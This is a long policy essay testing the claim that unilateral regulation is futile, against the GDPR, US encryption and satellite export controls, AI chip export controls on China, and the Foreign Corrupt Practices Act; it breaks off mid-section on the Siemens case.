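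The futility claim was half right about how countries would behave. Congress has not passed a comparable law, and the Chinese state can still monitor its citizens freely. But China and most other countries did restrict their companies. The ten-year period ends in May 2028, so Congress could still pass a law before then.

The claim that adversaries won't comply was wrong about the GDPR's effect. The law was meant to protect people in Europe, and foreign companies that want customers there have to comply or risk large fines. Clearview is an exception, but its copying of Europeans' photographs isn't leakage, because it would have copied them without the GDPR too.

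The inference is harder to judge, because nobody has convincingly measured the value of the privacy that Europeans gained. The law probably deprived Europe of many small apps and some investment, and someone who cares little about privacy could reasonably think it wasn't worth it. But its supporters wanted people to have enforceable rights over their data, and Europeans would have fewer such rights without the law. The inference therefore probably fails. The Commission itself wants to amend the GDPR while keeping its core.

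## Export controls on encryption and satellites

Export controls require sellers to get the government's permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad, and the government can refuse customers it distrusts. The controls depend on foreigners wanting to buy, whereas European data protection law reaches foreign companies because they want to sell to Europeans.

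The futility claim is different for export controls because nobody expects the refused buyer to comply. The control's success depends on whether other sellers refuse too. If a government turns away 100 buyers and 70 of them get an equivalent product from another country, the control has failed in 70 cases, much like leakage of 0.7. But a substitute may be worse or arrive years later, and a delay can be useful. Foreign availability can also grow over time, since the refused buyers' money helps foreign sellers improve their products.

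The United States keeps two main export control lists. The State Department runs the Munitions List, meant for weapons, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department runs a list of "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, explains why companies preferred Commerce. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and, by law, had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. The State Department had no deadline and could ignore foreign availability.

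### The limits on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and the simplest attack is to try every possible one:

number of possible keys = 2^(key length in bits)

Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, companies could freely export mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Banks could get stronger products, and the foreign offices of American companies usually could too. The National Research Council found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

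In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January a student at MIT did the same in eight days with one $83,000 machine, which could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key, the length used by the US government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), would have taken about 2,700 years.

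The controls helped the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Senior intelligence officials accepted that strong encryption would eventually spread but wanted to delay it. Licensing also showed them in detail what American companies were about to sell.

The Clinton administration offered to allow exports of encryption with longer keys if investigators could get access. In August 1995 it proposed to relax controls on 64-bit software if the keys were in "escrow", meaning a third party would hold copies that investigators could obtain. In late 1996 it moved non-military encryption to the Commerce list and allowed exports of 56-bit products if the manufacturer submitted a plan for products with key recovery, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Foreign competitors could then tell customers that American encryption came with a back door.

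### Counting foreign products

The Software Publishers Association, an industry group, made the strongest version of the futility claim, saying that the "only effect" of the controls was to harm American companies, which were losing business to countries without them. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had been collecting evidence for this claim since 1993, and by December 1997 its survey listed 656 foreign encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University study, updated the count to 805 products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used methods stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study.

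A list of products doesn't show how many people used them or how well they worked. The National Research Council examined brochures and manuals from the earlier survey and found a British product that accepted one-character keys, and a manual suggesting that a user named Bill might choose "billbum". American products of the same kind were probably no better. But nearly all the foreign products were separate security programs, and most people use encryption only when it is built into something they already want, such as a browser. A government study in January 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption.

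American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so weakening their products slowed the use of encryption abroad. The Council called the effect "nontrivial", with two reservations. Major powers already had practically unbreakable systems of their own. Americans, who could buy any encryption they liked, weren't using much either, so the controls explained only part of the delay.

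Foreign companies then began to fill the gap. Brokat, a German firm, offered banks stronger encryption than the exported Netscape and Microsoft browsers had. Within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a US government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American companies were also losing sales of other software. The Council couldn't estimate the size of the whole affected market to within a factor of 100.

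### The attempt to bring in allies

When buyers can get a controlled product from other countries, the obvious remedy is to persuade those countries to restrict it too. The main forum for this was the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996. Its members, including Russia and most of the large Western arms exporters, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each government still makes its own licensing decisions, and no member can veto another's sale.

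In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement simplified their controls on weaker encryption but extended them to mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits, which many countries had not controlled. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign feared in *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) that the change would reverse some of the recent relaxation of controls. The change was a partial success for American diplomacy, but governments could interpret the rule leniently, and Israel, one of the larger producers of encryption, wasn't a member.

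The United States gave up the strict limits soon afterwards. Companies had lobbied against them for years, members of Congress had introduced bills to relax them, and a federal judge had ruled in 1996 that encryption source code counted as speech. Under rules published on 14 January 2000, companies could sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a government review. They had to report some sales, and the government kept the power to review sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern", according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

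### Weaker security at home

The export limits also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no limit applied. Making and supporting two versions of a program is expensive, so companies often sold the weak one everywhere. Netscape offered Americans a stronger browser in a box, but far more of them used the 40-bit version because they could download it. The National Research Council concluded that export controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold at home.

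Some of the damage appeared much later. The rules had also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key. (Public keys need to be much longer than ordinary ones for the same security.) Browsers and web servers kept supporting these "export" modes after 2000 so that they could communicate with old software. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam. In both, someone who controls the connection alters the opening messages so that the two computers use a 512-bit export key. By then, breaking such a key took hours and cost about $100 in rented computing. DROWN, an attack published in 2016, exploited the old 40-bit encryption and threatened about a third of secure web servers. Engineers should have removed the export modes long before, but the modes existed only because of the controls.

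The claim was right that foreign companies would keep selling encryption, and their governments mostly controlled them less strictly. But it was probably wrong to imply that the controls would therefore have little effect. Defenders of the controls can fairly claim that they kept much of the world's traffic readable for several years, although the value of that intelligence is secret. By 1999 foreign products were good enough that the controls could not have delayed the spread of strong encryption much longer.

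The inference was probably right, but the main reason had little to do with rivals. By the mid-1990s, the 40-bit limit left American companies and their customers open to the same eavesdropping that the NSA wanted to do abroad. The Council recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export, raising the threshold over time, and not pushing escrow aggressively, but it still wanted some controls.

### Satellites on the Munitions List

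Controls on commercial communications satellites moved in the opposite direction. The Clinton administration had transferred the satellites from the Munitions List to the Commerce list in 1996. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and engineers from Loral and Hughes, two American satellite makers, reviewed China's investigation of the failure without a licence. The Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led the Chinese to the true cause. This alarmed Congress, because a country can use what it learns about rockets to improve its missiles. In 1998 Congress passed a law that put the satellites and all their parts back on the Munitions List from 15 March 1999.

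No other country with a space industry treated every commercial satellite as a weapon. The American rules also applied to foreign products that contained American parts on the Munitions List, so a European company that used one such part in a satellite needed American permission to sell the satellite to another country.

The claim that the controls were futile became common after the law took effect. Young (2009), in *Record Testimony*, told a House committee that the controls had "not prevented the rise of foreign space capabilities" and had sometimes encouraged it. He was presenting the findings of a group convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Many of the group's members came from the space industry.

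### The argument over market share

Most of the evidence for the damage came from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which gave three measures of the American share of the world market. The first column covers 1996–1998 for revenue and 1994–1998 for launches.

| American share | Before 1999 | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% | 52% | 42% |
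| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% | 66% | 62% |

Critics of the controls usually quoted the first row of the table or a steeper fall. The Space Review, an online magazine, reported a fall from 83 to 50 percent, while Breaking Defense, a news site, cited a CSIS figure showing a fall from about 70 percent to less than 30 percent by 2008. The last row is the fairest guide to competitiveness because it excludes the large fleets of small low-orbit satellites, such as Iridium's, that American companies launched in the late 1990s. Those fleets inflated the companies' earlier share, and without them the fall is only 10 percentage points.

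Even those 10 points may not all be due to the controls. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, notes that the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s hit American companies hard. The industry also records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order, so much of the "before" revenue came from satellites ordered while the Munitions List still applied. The strongest evidence against the usual account is that the American share was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, before the rules changed. Yet the *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, still cited the fall up to 2005.

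Hoffner's revenue figures include satellites that governments bought, so a rise in American military orders could have hidden continuing losses abroad.

Companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that they had lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. Hoffner puts the loss at about 1 percent of the industry's revenue but 17 percent of its foreign sales. The State Department had denied fewer than 1 percent of licence applications in those years, and the companies blamed most of the losses on slow processing. The companies had reason to overstate their losses, but a buyer with a launch date might well avoid a supplier who couldn't promise delivery.

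### The satellites without American parts

From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, advertised a version of its Spacebus 4000 satellite as "ITAR-free". It supposedly contained nothing from the US Munitions List, so the company could sell it to China or launch it there without US government approval. Chinese operators, who had stopped choosing satellites subject to American rules after 1999, bought European ones.

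The label turned out to be wrong. The State Department had been investigating since 2008. In August 2013, Thales Alenia Space announced that American suppliers had been misclassifying their parts since about 2000, according to SpaceNews, a trade newspaper. One of them, Aeroflex, had sent 100 custom-made chips to France for the Spacebus 4000, and China had launched satellites containing them. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million fine, half of it suspended. The State Department said the chips had given China "a more reliable satellite capability", SpaceNews reported. Thales Alenia Space had already dropped the product line.

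This weakens both sides' arguments. The ITAR-free satellite that reformers had used as their best example of foreign availability had depended on American chips. But the controls had also failed for a decade to keep those chips out of satellites launched from China.

### The reform and what it kept

The Departments of Defense and State opposed the law in their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), which concluded that keeping ordinary commercial satellites on the Munitions List put American manufacturers at a disadvantage with "no noticeable benefit to national security". In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions, and only 0.3 percent were denied or returned for lack of information.

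In a defence act for 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to move satellites between export control lists. SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014) reported in May that new rules returned most commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce list. The ban on sales to China stayed and still covered foreign satellites with American parts. Under the departments' proposal, even one specially designed American connector would block a European satellite from going to China.

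Defenders of the 1999 law could reply that its most useful provision required government monitors at technical meetings between American engineers and many foreign launch companies. The Departments of Defense and State thought expert advice would help a foreign military more than taking apart a satellite would, and they wanted to keep the monitoring but target it better. They also warned that even an ordinary commercial satellite could give a less experienced country basic military communications or the means to jam signals. Close control of sales to such countries probably did some good.

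For the satellite controls, the claim was right about behaviour, probably right about effect, and right in its inference. Other exporters never adopted comparable rules, and equivalent satellites were on sale in Europe. The United States could have kept the China ban and the monitors without regulating television satellites for Canada as weapons, an approach it has roughly followed since 2014.

### Why buyers had somewhere else to go

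Encryption was hard to withhold because it is mostly mathematics, which anyone can publish and a competent programmer can turn into software. Copying the software costs nothing, and it can be sent abroad over a telephone line. Starting a software company also takes little capital, so a single country with lax rules can supply the world.

Satellites need factories, testing equipment and years of experience, so fewer countries could make them. But European governments had wanted their own space industries long before 1999, for military reasons and for the jobs, and they often preferred to buy at home. The American rules gave them another reason to do so. Hoffner reports that in the Commerce Department's later survey, 257 organisations said export controls had led foreign customers to design out American parts or avoid buying them.

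## Export controls on advanced computer chips

Chinese companies that want the best AI chips have no alternative to suppliers bound by American law, because no other firm makes anything as good in large numbers. In the 2000s, by contrast, Chinese satellite operators could avoid American rules by ordering from France. The United States began restricting these chips for China in October 2022, so there are only four years of results, and it has changed the rules repeatedly in that time.

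### What the rules cover

AI developers train and run their models on chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the ban was meant to stop China from developing or running AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of chips.

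The 2022 rules also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, since a country with the machines could eventually make its own chips. A year later the department tightened the limits on chips, added more types of machine and extended the machine controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data.

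Making an AI chip takes several steps, and a handful of companies control each one. Nvidia designs the processor, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory. The factories use light to print circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese firms supply many of the other machines and materials. A programmer with a textbook could write encryption software, but these companies rely on skills they have developed over decades, which competitors can't learn from publications.

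American law also applies directly to the foreign companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need an American licence if the factory used American technology to make it. TSMC's factories use American technology, so the company can't legally make advanced AI chips for Chinese firms.

### Would allied suppliers fill the gap?

When American officials announced the controls in October 2022, they told reporters that the rules would become less effective if other countries didn't join, and that allies hadn't promised to do so. They went ahead anyway, counting on allies to follow. American makers of chipmaking machines were most at risk, because Dutch and Japanese competitors could take over their Chinese customers.

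Japan and the Netherlands joined the American controls within a year. Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023, and Dutch controls on the better versions of ASML's older lithography machines followed in September. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had been withholding permission to send the newest type to China since 2019.

The allied controls had gaps. ASML could still sell China less advanced machines, and China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. A factory can use such machines to print finer circuits by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slow and produces more defective chips. According to McGuire, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, obtained nearly three million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the American rules. Huawei also stockpiled Korean memory chips.

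But those were leftovers and illegal purchases. No allied company has become an open supplier of the best chips or machines, as European firms did with satellites. The prediction was wrong about advanced technology and partly right about older machines.

### Would China get the chips anyway?

Researchers who broadly supported the controls were among those who expected smuggling. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that smuggling was still relatively limited but expected it to grow. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, quotes a 2024 forecast by Sastry and colleagues that buyers would turn to smuggling and to renting chips over the internet. Gomes bases a futility claim on this forecast, arguing that restrictions tend to push demand into places where nobody can supervise it.

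Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed the controls, but in 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. Evidence of smuggling would have strengthened the case for stricter rules on Nvidia's customers.

There is now a great deal of evidence of chips being diverted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI computing, collects court cases and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, so a newer chip counts as more than one. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Most of the allegations are unproven, but many other shipments have presumably escaped notice.

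To estimate the total, Epoch AI worked from both ends of the trade. At the export end, the basic calculation is

smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first took the chips known to have reached China and divided by the share of smuggling that investigators discover. For example, if the known cases involve 100,000 chips and 80 percent of them reached China, the true total is 320,000 if investigators discover a quarter of all smuggling, and 160,000 if they discover half. Nobody knows the discovery rate, and Epoch allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The second method multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The two methods gave central estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their similarity is reassuring,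 although both rely partly on the same journalism.

The table shows how the result compares with earlier estimates, in H100-equivalents. The figures in brackets are 90 percent ranges.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

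These three findings are not independent, because ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used part of the CNAS method. CNAS (2025) said that smuggled chips could have supplied from 1 to 40 percent of the computing power that China acquired for training models in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives separate evidence from trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures rarely match exactly, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain as careless bookkeeping.

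Chinese companies can also use the chips without importing them, by renting Nvidia servers over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Until November 2026 such renting was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Guidance in May 2026 stressed that firms headquartered in China need a licence to obtain the chips even in other countries, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), but renting remained possible.

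Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and an Nvidia audit in late 2025 initially failed to find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

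Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The prediction that China would get many of the chips anyway was right.

### Washington's changes of mind

The American government has also let China buy some of the chips legally. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits, and China bought almost $18 billion worth before the Trump administration began to require licences for it in April 2025. Over the next three months, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. In July the administration lifted the H20 restriction. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, which McGuire thinks was a tactic to get permission to buy better ones.

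In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, officials would review licence applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers had to show that American customers had enough chips and submit the chips to independent testing in the United States.

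McGuire warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. IFP, another Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the January rule could allow up to one million. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. The Chinese government seems to have limited the damage to the controls by pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

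The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

The claim that adversaries won't comply is about rivals' behavior, but the United States kept changing its own chip controls, partly because officials believed Huawei was catching up.

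### The rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to remote access. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs the controls, said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the terms. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, or whose parent company is. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, where

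total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that are linked to work as a single system count together towards the limit. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

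The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that someone will divert them. American-owned data centres there can qualify for an exemption.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, reacted within days by dropping a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told reporters that it expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)).

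Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but fell behind schedule. One of the sources expected the new rule to push the launch into 2027. But part of the original delay occurred because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training one model on another's answers), not because of the chip controls.

Unnamed people made these forecasts when the rule was a week old, but the forecasts fit what Chinese developers had said before. DeepSeek's cheap and capable models made critics doubt the controls in early 2025, but a company that uses chips efficiently can still benefit from having more. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025, as McGuire points out.

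### Would China build its own?

Huang has been the best-known proponent of this prediction. He told the Financial Times in 2023 that China would build its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones, and by May 2025 he was calling the controls a failure. He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but he also knew the industry as well as anyone.

Part of the prediction has come true. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, and cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips that year. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 processors, while a comparable Nvidia system links 72, but Huawei's uses nearly four times as much power.

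But Huawei is far behind in both quality and quantity. In a separate report on Huawei, Epoch AI finds that the company's best chip of 2026 does 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which is four years older. Comparisons more favorable to Huawei use 4-bit calculations, which Nvidia didn't design the H100 to do.

| Estimated production in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
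| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even that output depends on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpiles in 2026, and estimates that with only Chinese memory its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

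The research firm SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about China's factories. It forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would soon have the capacity to make millions of Huawei processors a month. But according to McGuire, SemiAnalysis also expected the memory shortage to limit Huawei to 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025. The two forecasts are compatible because the processors are useless without memory.

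Huawei's output is better compared with the chips China would have bought without the controls than with Nvidia's worldwide output. Before the controls began, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. If China would have bought a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, that would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's production replaces at most 19 percent of them. The share made because of the controls is smaller still, since Huawei was making AI chips before 2022 and would have made some of these anyway. Other Chinese firms also make AI chips, but they would have to outproduce Huawei by a wide margin to bring the total replaced to half.

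So far, China has tried to build its own advanced chips, as predicted, but has not succeeded. That could change in the 2030s. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits in 2030, which would get around some of the limits of its older chipmaking machines. Nvidia expects to do the same in 2028, with better machines.

### What China would have had without the controls

Smuggling and renting chips have weakened the controls far more than Chinese factories or allied suppliers have. Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the controls, so it is uncertain whether smuggling and renting cancelled half of the intended benefit.

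ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The world total was about 20 million. If almost half of China's total was smuggled or rented, that makes roughly 1.3 million, which leaves 1.5 million bought legally or made in China. The share of the shortfall that evasion filled is then

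1.3 million ÷ (what China would have had − 1.5 million)

| China's share of the world total without controls | What China would have had | Shortfall before smuggling and renting | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 million | 1.5 million | 87% |
| 20% | 4 million | 2.5 million | 52% |
| 25% | 5 million | 3.5 million | 37% |

The answer is above or below one half depending on a disputed assumption. Supporters of the controls can cite Nvidia's past sales to justify using the last two rows. McGuire notes that American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and says the main reason is that the Chinese companies can't get chips. A critic could answer that American spending has grown so fast that China's share would have fallen anyway, which would support using the first row.

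Not all of the 1.3 million is evasion, because Chinese companies with customers abroad would have rented some foreign data centres even without the controls. But some of the chips made in China exist only because of the controls, and they should also be subtracted from the benefit.

Renting was also a gap in Washington's controls, and the November rule may close much of it. If smuggling had been the only option, smuggled chips would have filled 19 to 44 percent of the shortfall in these examples, based on Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. At the top of Epoch's range, 1.6 million, they would have filled more than half in the first two rows. Smuggling may increase now that renting is harder, as it did when the H20 was off the market.

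The case for dropping the controls is weaker than the case that they leak. Even in the first row, China has less computing power than it would have had without them, and Chinese developers pay more for it and can't count on keeping it. But the controls also made the United States give up Nvidia's sales and gave Beijing another reason to finance a chip industry it had wanted for years. If that industry becomes a serious exporter in the 2030s, Huang's warning will look much more convincing than it does now. The value of the delay depends on how important the next few years of AI development turn out to be.

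The ten-year period runs until October 2032. For now, the futility claim is wrong about how other suppliers behave, the evidence is too evenly balanced to judge whether it is right about the effect, and its inference is probably wrong.

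## The US ban on bribing foreign officials

In 1977 the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. It was the first attempt by any country to criminalise bribery outside its own borders, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Bribery Beyond Borders* (2025). Foreign competitors could pay the bribes instead and win the contracts, because any company with money can pay a bribe, whereas very few can make an advanced AI chip.

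### The scandals behind the law

In 1973 the prosecutors investigating Watergate found that companies had made illegal political contributions in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, looked into how the companies had hidden the money and found that many had also been paying foreign officials. It invited other companies to come forward. More than 450 admitted questionable or illegal payments totaling over $300 million, according to *Impact Of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act On U.S. Business* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

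The aircraft maker Lockheed caused the most embarrassment. Longobardi's *Reviewing the Situation* describes how its bribery scandal reached the Italian government and Prince Bernhard, the husband of the Dutch queen. In Japan, prosecutors arrested a former prime minister. All three countries were American allies, and Congress concluded that bribery damaged foreign relations. It also thought bribes were unethical and that companies could succeed without them.

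Congress passed the act unanimously that December, according to the SEC Historical Society. One part forbids companies to give or offer a foreign official anything of value to win or keep business. The other requires companies with shares traded in the United States to keep accurate books, because companies usually disguise bribes as other expenses, such as consultants' fees. A company could be fined up to $1 million for bribery, and its managers could go to prison.

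### The complaint about foreign competitors

The futility claim did little to slow the bill but became common once the law was in force. In the early 1980s the Heritage Foundation reported the criticism that the act had cost American companies exports "without reducing the level of foreign corruption". It pointed out that no other major trading nation held its companies to the same standard.

That was true, and some governments subsidised the practice. German companies could deduct foreign bribes from their taxable profits until the late 1990s. At a tax rate of 50 percent, German taxpayers paid half of each bribe. France allowed similar deductions.

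In November 1981 the US Senate passed a bill to weaken the act. The bill's text, reprinted in *Appendix II* (1982) of a law journal, said the problem of corrupt payments "demands an international approach". The House never passed the bill, so American companies remained bound by a law their competitors didn't have.

### Did American companies lose business?

The GAO sent questionnaires to 250 large industrial companies. More than 30 percent of those with foreign business said they had lost some of that business because of the act, while the majority reported little or no effect. The largest companies were more likely to report losses. In a separate survey of aircraft and construction firms, 54 percent said the act had hurt them. Companies that wanted the law changed had a reason to report losses, but when the SEC asked the public for evidence of harm in 1980, it received only 14 replies.

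American exports had risen since 1977, even to the regions where a White House task force thought the act did the most damage. A Commerce Department official told the GAO that a cheaper dollar explained the increase and that exports would have grown faster without the act. As with leakage, judging the act's effect depends on what would have happened without it.

In *Forbidden Payment*, the economist James Hines tried to get around this problem by comparing countries where bribery was common with countries where it was rare. If the act hurt American companies, their business should have done worse in the bribe-prone countries after 1977. Hines used four measures, including investment and aircraft exports, and found that American activity there "fell sharply". He concluded that the act had weakened American companies without making bribery much less important. But a debt crisis or a revolution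 in several bribe-prone countries would produce the same pattern.

Other researchers found no such losses. In 1984 John Graham compared the American share of imports in countries where US embassies had reported bribery as a problem with the American share elsewhere, and found no sign that the act had made a difference. In 1997 Shang-Jin Wei found that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but no more than investors from other rich countries did. Multinational Monitor's *U.S. Companies Outbribe Each Other Overseas* (1982) used Justice Department data on 54 investigations to argue that American companies were often competing against bribes from other American companies. If every American company had obeyed the ban, the United States would have lost little business in those contracts.

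A later study suggests how these findings could fit together. Crippa, a political scientist, studied the investments of 3,871 firms between 2006 and 2011, by which time many countries had similar laws. He found that firms under such laws were less likely to invest in very corrupt countries but lost no business in moderately corrupt ones, where bribes bought little that a company couldn't get legally. American companies in the 1980s may likewise have suffered serious losses in a few countries and industries, with little effect on the national totals.

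### Twenty years to a treaty

American companies had asked Congress to weaken the law. When that failed, they had a reason to want the same law for everybody else. In 1988 Congress narrowed some of the act's provisions and told the president to negotiate an agreement with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Talks began in 1989.

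For several years the other governments had little reason to agree. They faced a prisoner's dilemma: each wanted less bribery overall, but its own exporters gained from paying bribes. The Clinton administration tried to embarrass them into agreeing by complaining publicly about contracts that foreign companies had won with bribes. Some of the evidence came from intelligence agencies. The US government was still publishing estimates of such contracts in 2002, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The US anticorruption record in principle and practice* (2002). Corruption scandals in Europe had also made voters there less tolerant, and Transparency International, a new campaign group, began ranking countries by how corrupt they seemed.

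The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention followed in December 1997 and took effect in 1999. Its original members accounted for 64 percent of world exports and 85 percent of overseas investment, according to *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017). Each member must make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Members inspect one another's laws and prosecutions and publish the results. No country can veto the report on itself, but the only penalty for a government that does nothing is bad publicity.

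Many governments did very little at first. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into a huge Saudi contract held by BAE Systems, its largest arms company, citing national security. American prosecutors pursued BAE instead, and in 2010 it agreed to pay them $400 million.

### How the United States reached Siemens

The United States didn't have to wait for foreign governments, because the act had always applied to foreign companies with shares traded in America. In 1998 Congress extended it to any foreign company that acts on American territory to further a bribe. Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016) recounts that prosecutions were rare for the law's first two decades and became common only after the international agreements.

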